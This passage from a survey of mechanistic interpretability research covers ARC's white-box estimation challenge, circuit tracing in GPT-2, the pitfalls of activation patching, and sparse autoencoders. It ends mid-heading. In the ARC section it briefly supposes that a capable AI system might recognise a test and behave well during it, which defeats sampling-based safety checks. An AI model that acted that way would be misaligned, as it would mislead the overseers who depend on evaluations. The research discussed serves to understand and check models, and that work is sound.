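| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 1 higher than the latest number, so the maximum must be 5 and the latest number 4. Neuron 1 shows that leaving out the 3 doesn't change this difference, but neuron 6 shows that leaving out the 5 reduces it to zero. The 4 is therefore the largest of the remaining numbers, and so the second-largest overall. ARC's researchers extended this idea by hand-building a network with 22 hidden neurons. It computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn, and its answer is right 99% of the time.

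That left 11 neurons in the trained network undecoded. The five decoded neurons are readable because most of their incoming weights are close to zero, so each can be written as a short formula. Most of the others have substantial connections to many neurons, and a ReLU applied to a dozen or more terms rarely simplifies to anything a person would recognise. The hand-built network did not help much with these, because the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to its parts. It also has six more neurons than the trained network, so the trained network must be doing something more compact.

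Even the five formulas are approximate, because they ignore small weights and round the others. The errors grow for neurons that depend on other approximated neurons, and the researchers did not account for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers the explanation incomplete, partly because of these errors but mainly because it has not led to an adequate estimate of how often the network is right. ARC says an estimate that merely matched sampling would be a major research breakthrough, and it has set this as a public challenge.

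At least two readers of the forum LessWrong took up the challenge in the comments. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992). The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produced this formula, and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

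Martin Keane went further, proposing that the network's activations move along a spiral as it reads the list and that the output weights convert the angle they reach into a position, a little like the clock in modular addition. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane also worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once that pattern is known, every step is linear, so all the steps can be multiplied together into a single matrix. Each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers among the ten positions has its own matrix.

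Much of this came from observing the network's activations, but someone replied that ARC's test requires deducing such patterns from the weights. Keane reported getting close to an accuracy estimate, but was not sure that the later work followed ARC's brief. Nobody seems to have published a full explanation since. Hilton, Christiano and Wu still described good estimates as hard to achieve for trained networks, even tiny ones, in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026).

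### Whether the tests ask too much

Most people would say they understood a network if they could describe its method and predict its answers in new cases. They would not expect to need to calculate its accuracy to a fraction of a percentage point, or to do so with as little computation as running the network 10,000 times. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, being able to control a network more precisely can also count as understanding it. The formulas for the five neurons are real knowledge about the 432-parameter network, and someone could use them to predict the effect of removing one of those neurons.

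An explanation may also do well on ARC's tests without providing understanding in the ordinary sense. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, expect most networks to have structure too complex for people to understand fully. They want explanations in a formal language and an algorithm that turns these explanations into estimates. The explanations might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. ARC says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this approach.

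ARC wants such estimates mainly because some failures are too rare or too well hidden for sampling to find. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if a model's output meets three conditions. If each condition holds once in a million cases, and someone can show from the structure of the model that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe to appear would take about 10¹⁸. A highly capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well during it, in which case even a very large number of samples would be misleading.

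This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but not to judge all interpretability research by them. Someone who wants to know why a model refused a particular request does not need to know how often it refuses requests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems and measure progress by results.

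ARC replies that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a full explanation of a language model would have to explain how it does this. That argument is hard to dispute if the goal is a full explanation, but it is less convincing for people who only want to answer narrower questions. The tests are still useful to them because they show how much a persuasive partial account can leave out. Without the tests, five decoded neurons and a hand-built network that is right 99% of the time might easily have passed for a solution.

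### Estimates for untrained networks

ARC has since concentrated on networks with random weights, which is how every network starts out before training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running it. This is easy for a single neuron. If a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the standard bell curve, then 3x₁ + 4x₂ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average of its ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2. Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly and are no longer independent. The method, a form of cumulant propagation, carries averages, variances and more complicated statistics from layer to layer.

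For a random network with n neurons per layer, the best version of the method reaches the same accuracy as sampling about n times faster, as long as the network is wide enough for its depth. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. They did even better on rare events. A million runs of a network will probably not produce an event with a probability of one in 100 million, but with a similar amount of computation the method could sometimes estimate such a probability to within 30%.

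These results do not apply to the 432-parameter network, because training creates dependencies between weights that random networks do not have. Hilton compares the results to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on it, in which entrants could use any method, including sampling. Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. However, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the most successful methods in the first full phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed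 to entries in October, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. The first phase shows only what contestants had found so far, so it does not refute ARC's expectation, but sampling is clearly hard to beat on deep networks, even untrained ones.

ARC had also hoped to prove a stronger conjecture than the matching sampling principle. With N samples, the squared error of sampling falls in proportion to 1/N. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so adding up the squared errors for every N gives an infinite total. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always makes this total finite, which requires its squared error to fall slightly faster than 1/N. Researchers could then have searched for mechanistic methods by looking for this property, without defining "mechanistic". AI systems in particular are much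 better at working with a purely formal target.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced on December 4, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this does not work in general. They had found methods with a finite total for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, and ARC verified the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean. They therefore consider the main conjecture very likely false. A finite total is also not a reliable sign that a method is mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run a process on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often achieve a finite total too, but they only observe outputs.

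The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires a method to equal sampling, and Hilton and colleagues say it has only slightly lowered their confidence in that principle. They spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now think it was a mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI systems were likely to be able to solve soon.

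## Tracing one grammar task in GPT-2 and testing the explanation

A person could look at every weight in the 432-parameter network, yet most of its neurons still made no sense. With a language model, researchers usually try to explain one narrow behaviour and ignore the rest. The best-known attempt concerns GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which heads produce that answer and how.

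They generated thousands of such sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. To measure the model's preference, they subtracted its score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. This "logit difference" averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, presumably because words such as "the" or "her" could also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so accuracy seems to depend on the sentences and the scoring.

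### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues located the important heads with activation patching, which works like this for a single head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a changed sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
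4. Compare the new logit difference with the old one.

If the difference drops sharply, the head was carrying information about the names, and the model was using that information. The changed sentence has the same grammar as the original, so the patch leaves the head's other contributions mostly unchanged.

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding to the final vector, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which sends the replacement only to chosen destinations. They looked first for the heads that directly affect the answer, then for the heads that influence those, and so on backwards through the model.

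### The circuit

They found a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven types. In the example sentence, the heads do the following:

| Type of head | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", use the record at "went" to find the same position |
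| S-inhibition (4 heads) | At "to", collect that position and steer the name movers away from it |
| Name mover (3 heads) | At "to", put most weight on "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Lower the score of the name they put weight on |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

The circuit therefore finds the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the other. Several experiments support these descriptions. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads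 mainly pass on the repeated name's position (for example, that it is the second name) and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

The negative name movers are odd because they make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The labels describe what the heads do in these sentences. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single attention head, like a single neuron, can have several unrelated roles. For example, researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated patterns of text, but here these heads supply a position.

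The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues kept every MLP layer in place during their tests and did not explain what these layers contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues removed every head outside it. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, taken from the same template. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit alone. They used three criteria:

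- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's 3.56.
- **Completeness:** The circuit and the model should stay close after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small.
- **Minimality:** Every head should matter. For each one, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes this head's contribution visible. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

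Testing for completeness can reveal a failure that testing for faithfulness misses. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to do the task, and a researcher finds only one. The circuit looks faithful because that copy can do the task alone. But if we remove that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer do the task, while the model still can because it has the other copy.

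Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole types of head produced only small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues built subsets by repeatedly adding the head that widened the gap most, they reached a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit failed this test. The subsets mixed heads of several types, and nobody could say what they had in common.

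A simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but even tests on random subsets showed that it was less complete.

The explanation did help to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

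### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had hardly affected the output before, started copying the name. Of the eight strongest, four behaved much like name movers even before the removal. The rest were more varied, and one seemed to copy the subject of the sentence.

Path patching had already shown that the name movers contribute a lot, but this ablation alone would have made them look unimportant, as with the OR network. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours models that still work without them.

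### The choice of replacement

An 87% score sounds like a property of the circuit, but it also depends on how the researchers removed the other parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit with several variations:

- Cutting individual connections between heads, instead of removing whole heads, raised the score substantially.
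- Replacing activations with those from one changed sentence, instead of an average over many, tended to lower it.
- Removing activations at every word, including the words where the circuit's heads do their work, lowered it.
- Using more sentences to calculate the average raised it.

Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one. Others scored above 100%, meaning that it favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did. The method closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, which specified connections at particular words, had a median score well over 100%.

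The score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores, and that the scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

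Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because different replacements test different things. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct algorithm was known. In one of them, one connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with zero destroys that information, but replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under the first method. Three automatic search algorithms recovered the correct circuit exactly when they used the same replacement method that had been used to define it.

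Similarly, replacing activations in GPT-2 with zeros would also remove whatever makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with averages over similar sentences leaves it in place. Researchers can use either method, as long as they state which. But the choice of method does not explain why averaging in a different order changes the result, or why the match on individual sentences is poor.

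### A patch that creates its own effect

Whole heads are fairly coarse parts, so researchers also patch single directions in a layer's activations. If v is a vector of length one, patching along v changes only how far the activations extend in that direction:

new activations = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Here h is the vector of activations for the current input, and h′ is the same vector for the other input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer in the expected way even if the model does not normally use that direction.

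Their simplest example has one input x and three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. The first neuron is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would change the output if it were not. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would if the direction carried the input. But the patch didn't change the third neuron. It used the difference between the two inputs in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one.

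Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. They looked for the signal that controls which position the name movers ignore by patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. They chose which directions to patch using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it changes the model's answers as intended. They applied this search to an MLP layer that did not seem to matter for the task and to the residual stream at the same depth, which carries the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

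| Patched activations | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Chosen direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Chosen direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for its original answer, but patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that does not affect the rest of the model. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, which suggests that the search method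 can find real signals as well as false ones.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They blame the GPT-2 results on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the three-neuron example depends on how we describe the network, since rotating its hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction look like the genuine one. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate parts of the model, so the distinction is less arbitrary there. Which pathway a patch uses matters for understanding how the model normally works, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

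### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even without dormant pathways, a single network may have several explanations that pass the same tests. This differs from the modular addition case, in which separate networks had learned different algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each one, they then listed every way of labeling its neurons with logic gates that fitted the activations. Each circuit had 536 such labelings on average, for a total of 45,543.

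An invented network shows how one neuron can fit two labels. It has the hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is ½(1 + h₁ − h₂ − 3h₃):

| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we count any positive value of h₁ as "on", h₁ computes OR, and the network seems to check for "at least one, but not both". If we count only values above 1.5 as "on", h₁ computes AND, and the network seems to rule out "neither" and "both". Each explanation gives the right output for all four inputs.

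Patching rules out some explanations of this kind, but Méloux and colleagues found that many pass this test. They took two candidate algorithms for XOR and copied neuron values from one input to another, looking for groups of neurons that always behaved like an algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches under patching from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. These counts are too low because the team skipped the densest circuits. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network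 that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Toy networks may exaggerate the problem, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who thinks it disappears in large models should show why. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either, since several explanations were equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation that describes a completely different algorithm. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists do something similar when they use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions.

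Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network does have one ideal explanation. They distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The second standard is stricter than the 87% score for GPT-2, which is based only on outputs. But to apply it, researchers still have to decide how to translate activations into steps, and many of the competing accounts of XOR came from that decision.

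### Searching larger networks

Nobody can list all the circuits in a model of realistic size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. An algorithm could skip most of them, as CORELS does with rule lists, but Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, whose work Méloux and colleagues cite, proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable even for plain multi-layer networks. This means that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves every case.

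Such proofs concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. In practice, researchers score each part or connection separately and keep the ones with large effects. This shortcut is fast, but it can miss parts that substitute for each other.

### When any algorithm fits

The patching test that Méloux and colleagues used comes from the theory of causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, then maps the network's activations to those variables. The researcher copies a variable's value from one input to another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer. The share of cases in which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

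For the names task, the algorithm could use one variable to record whether the giver is named first or second. In "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the giver is named second, so the algorithm answers with the first name, "Mary". If we replace the variable's value with "first", copied from another sentence, the algorithm answers "John", and the network should also answer "John" after the matching change to its activations.

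Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the theory does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
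- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

This is roughly because an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, the map can recover it, calculate whatever variables the algorithm needs, and choose activations that make the later layers produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The second and third conditions are the most demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds in transformers with random weights, but they acknowledge that the third can fail.

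They also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. Using a small neural network as the map, they matched the names algorithm almost perfectly to language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The match was just as good when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Accuracy near 100% on this test is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm, unless we know how flexible the map was.

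Testing the map on new inputs can help expose a false match. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of the flexible map fell sharply. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it will work on new inputs. But this test does not always expose a false match. In the other experiments, the maps worked on unseen test data.

Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map fitted poorly at first and improved as the model learned the task. However, the restriction assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though such variables exist in small recurrent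 networks. A linear map may miss a variable that is stored non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The simplest linear maps, which only rotate the activations, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but more flexible ones were more likely to produce false pathways.

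### Standards for causal claims

Recent work has tried to clarify what a successful intervention shows. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention, but this doesn't show where in the network each variable is. To claim a location, a researcher also has to assign each variable a separate part of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that more than one map between an algorithm and a network may fit, and compares circuits across networks using simplified representations of those circuits.

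The GPT-2 circuit finding is easy to overstate, like many of the claims that Joshi and colleagues checked. The evidence supports the claim that these heads account for much of GPT-2's performance on these sentences when the MLP layers are left in place, but not the broader claim that GPT-2 always identifies indirect objects this way. Barez and colleagues describe growing demands for falsifiable, reproducible claims and propose a shared framework for evaluating them.

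Researchers now also want AI agents to find circuits automatically. The GPT-2 circuit gives them a known answer to test agents against, but that answer is widely available online, so an agent that gets it right may have reproduced it from its training data without analysing the model at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The description is correct about the name movers and S-inhibition heads, refers to "canonical heads" from published work, and credits the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the discoverers worked at Redwood Research.

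## Splitting a network's activity into features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers traced the GPT-2 circuit using attention heads as its parts because the architecture already separates them. But a head can have several roles, and many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. From 2023 to 2025, the most popular solution was to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find better parts. This method relies on a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic.

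### Three features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to do this.

Suppose a network has to record three features using only two numbers. It can give them three arrows of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

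w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's arrow. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, so each reading also includes −0.5 times the strength of every other feature. This unwanted addition is called interference. A ReLU removes it if only one feature is active:

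| Active features | Stored vector | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three are active, the arrows cancel out. So the arrangement is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If the features occur independently, two or more will coincide on half of all inputs when each is present half the time, but on only about one input in 3,400 when each is present 1% of the time.

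Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions and then recover them. Each feature mattered 0.7 times as much as the one before. A linear network kept only the five most important features. A network with a ReLU at the end did the same when the features were always present, but stored more features as they became rarer.

Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. In the example, all three features affect the first of the two stored numbers. But these experiments used tiny networks and invented data, and some researchers doubt that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large models.

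### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

The purpose of an SAE is to recover the arrows when nobody knows them in advance. It has two layers. The encoder turns a model's activation vector x into a long list of numbers, most of which should be zero, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of the i-th entry in the list and dᵢ is the direction it stands for. Training also sets the encoder's weights eᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise

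‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries at zero. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from many nonzero entries at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the original neurons. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty without making the list sparser.

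The penalty also pushes activations below the features' true strengths. Suppose only one feature is active, its true strength is s, and its direction has length one. The SAE then minimises (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. If λ is 1, a feature with a strength of 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 gets an activation of zero. Templeton and colleagues believe this "shrinkage" does significant harm. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstructions worse. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the choice of λ can't be checked against them.

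### Thirty-four million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token.

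Many entries responded to things that were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had learned only from text. Another responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme programs, including division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Most entries were not copies of individual neurons, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

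The researchers then fixed individual entries at chosen values while the model ran, which is called steering. When they set the bridge entry to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the code-error entry to three times its maximum, Claude produced a false error message for a correct program. When they made the same entry strongly negative, Claude gave the output a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Turning up an entry for addition made Claude answer 3 for a program that multiplied 1 by 2, and explain that the program returned a sum.

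This is good evidence that the entries affect the model's behaviour as expected, because the researchers named them from texts where they were active and tested them in texts where they were inactive. But a value of ten times the maximum never arises in normal use, so such an experiment, like the patches that Makelov and colleagues studied, can produce effects that a direction may not usually have.

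Ablation stays closer to normal use. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the words "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and had it choose between "sad" and "happy". They then set each active feature to zero in turn. Of the two features with the largest effect on the choice, one responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to sadness.

The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Because variance is squared, the unexplained part could be up to 59% as large as the typical variation in the activations (√0.35 ≈ 0.59). In the largest SAE, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

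Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have an entry than rare ones. Extrapolating, the researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own entry only in an SAE with about a billion working entries. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude took.

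### Features that split or absorb each other

The features an SAE finds also depend on how many it is set to learn. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. Some larger SAEs also had features for concepts missing from the smaller ones, such as a group about earthquakes. Splitting matters little to someone looking for text about San Francisco, but it makes it hard to say how many features the model has or which SAE's features are the model's basic parts.

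Absorption is more troublesome because it makes an entry fail to activate in cases that its label covers. Suppose a model has one direction for "place in California" and another, at right angles to it, for "San Francisco". Every mention of San Francisco activates both with a strength of 1. An SAE with a separate entry for each direction would incur a penalty of 2λ. If the San Francisco entry instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could reconstruct the same vector without the California entry, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ.

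Training therefore favours a San Francisco entry that absorbs part of the California feature. The California entry would then activate for Los Angeles and San Diego but not for San Francisco. Anyone who used it to find every mention of California would miss the mentions of San Francisco, even though the entry looked correct in every example that activated it.

### Different lists from different starting points

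Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights can learn different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. It happens because very different lists of features can achieve almost the same loss, similar to the Rashomon sets that Rudin described for risk scores.

Limited space could be one cause of this. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept at a certain frequency had an even chance of getting its own entry. If random starting weights decided which concepts got one, a second SAE would contain only half of the concepts the first had found at that frequency. An entry that appears in only one of the two SAEs could still be useful for steering, but it would be hard to argue that it was one of the model's natural parts.

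### Features that are not single directions

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, and the feature's activation as an amount along that direction. The modular addition network described earlier does not fit this scheme, because it represents numbers as points on circles, and a circle needs two dimensions.

An SAE with 113 entries could still rebuild that network's representation of its 113 possible inputs, using one entry for each number. Each entry would have an obvious label, such as "57". But the list would not show that the numbers lie on circles, the fact that explains how the network adds them. Templeton and colleagues consider it quite plausible that large models also contain multidimensional features.

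### Similar scores on random networks

Nobody can read 34 million entries, so researchers ask a language model to describe and score them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so there was nothing consistent to find.

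For each SAE, they sampled 100 entries. A language model read examples of text that activated an entry and described the entry. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in further examples had activated the entry. Scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random copies of the smallest models, however, scored lower than the originals.

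The likely explanation is that even a random network treats the word "Tuesday" fairly consistently, so an SAE can find an entry for it and a language model can easily describe that entry. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, entries became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but in the random models they did not. The SAEs had therefore found something the trained models had learned that the standard scores did not reflect. A high average score is weak evidence unless researchers also report the score for a random network.

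### A comparison with simple probes

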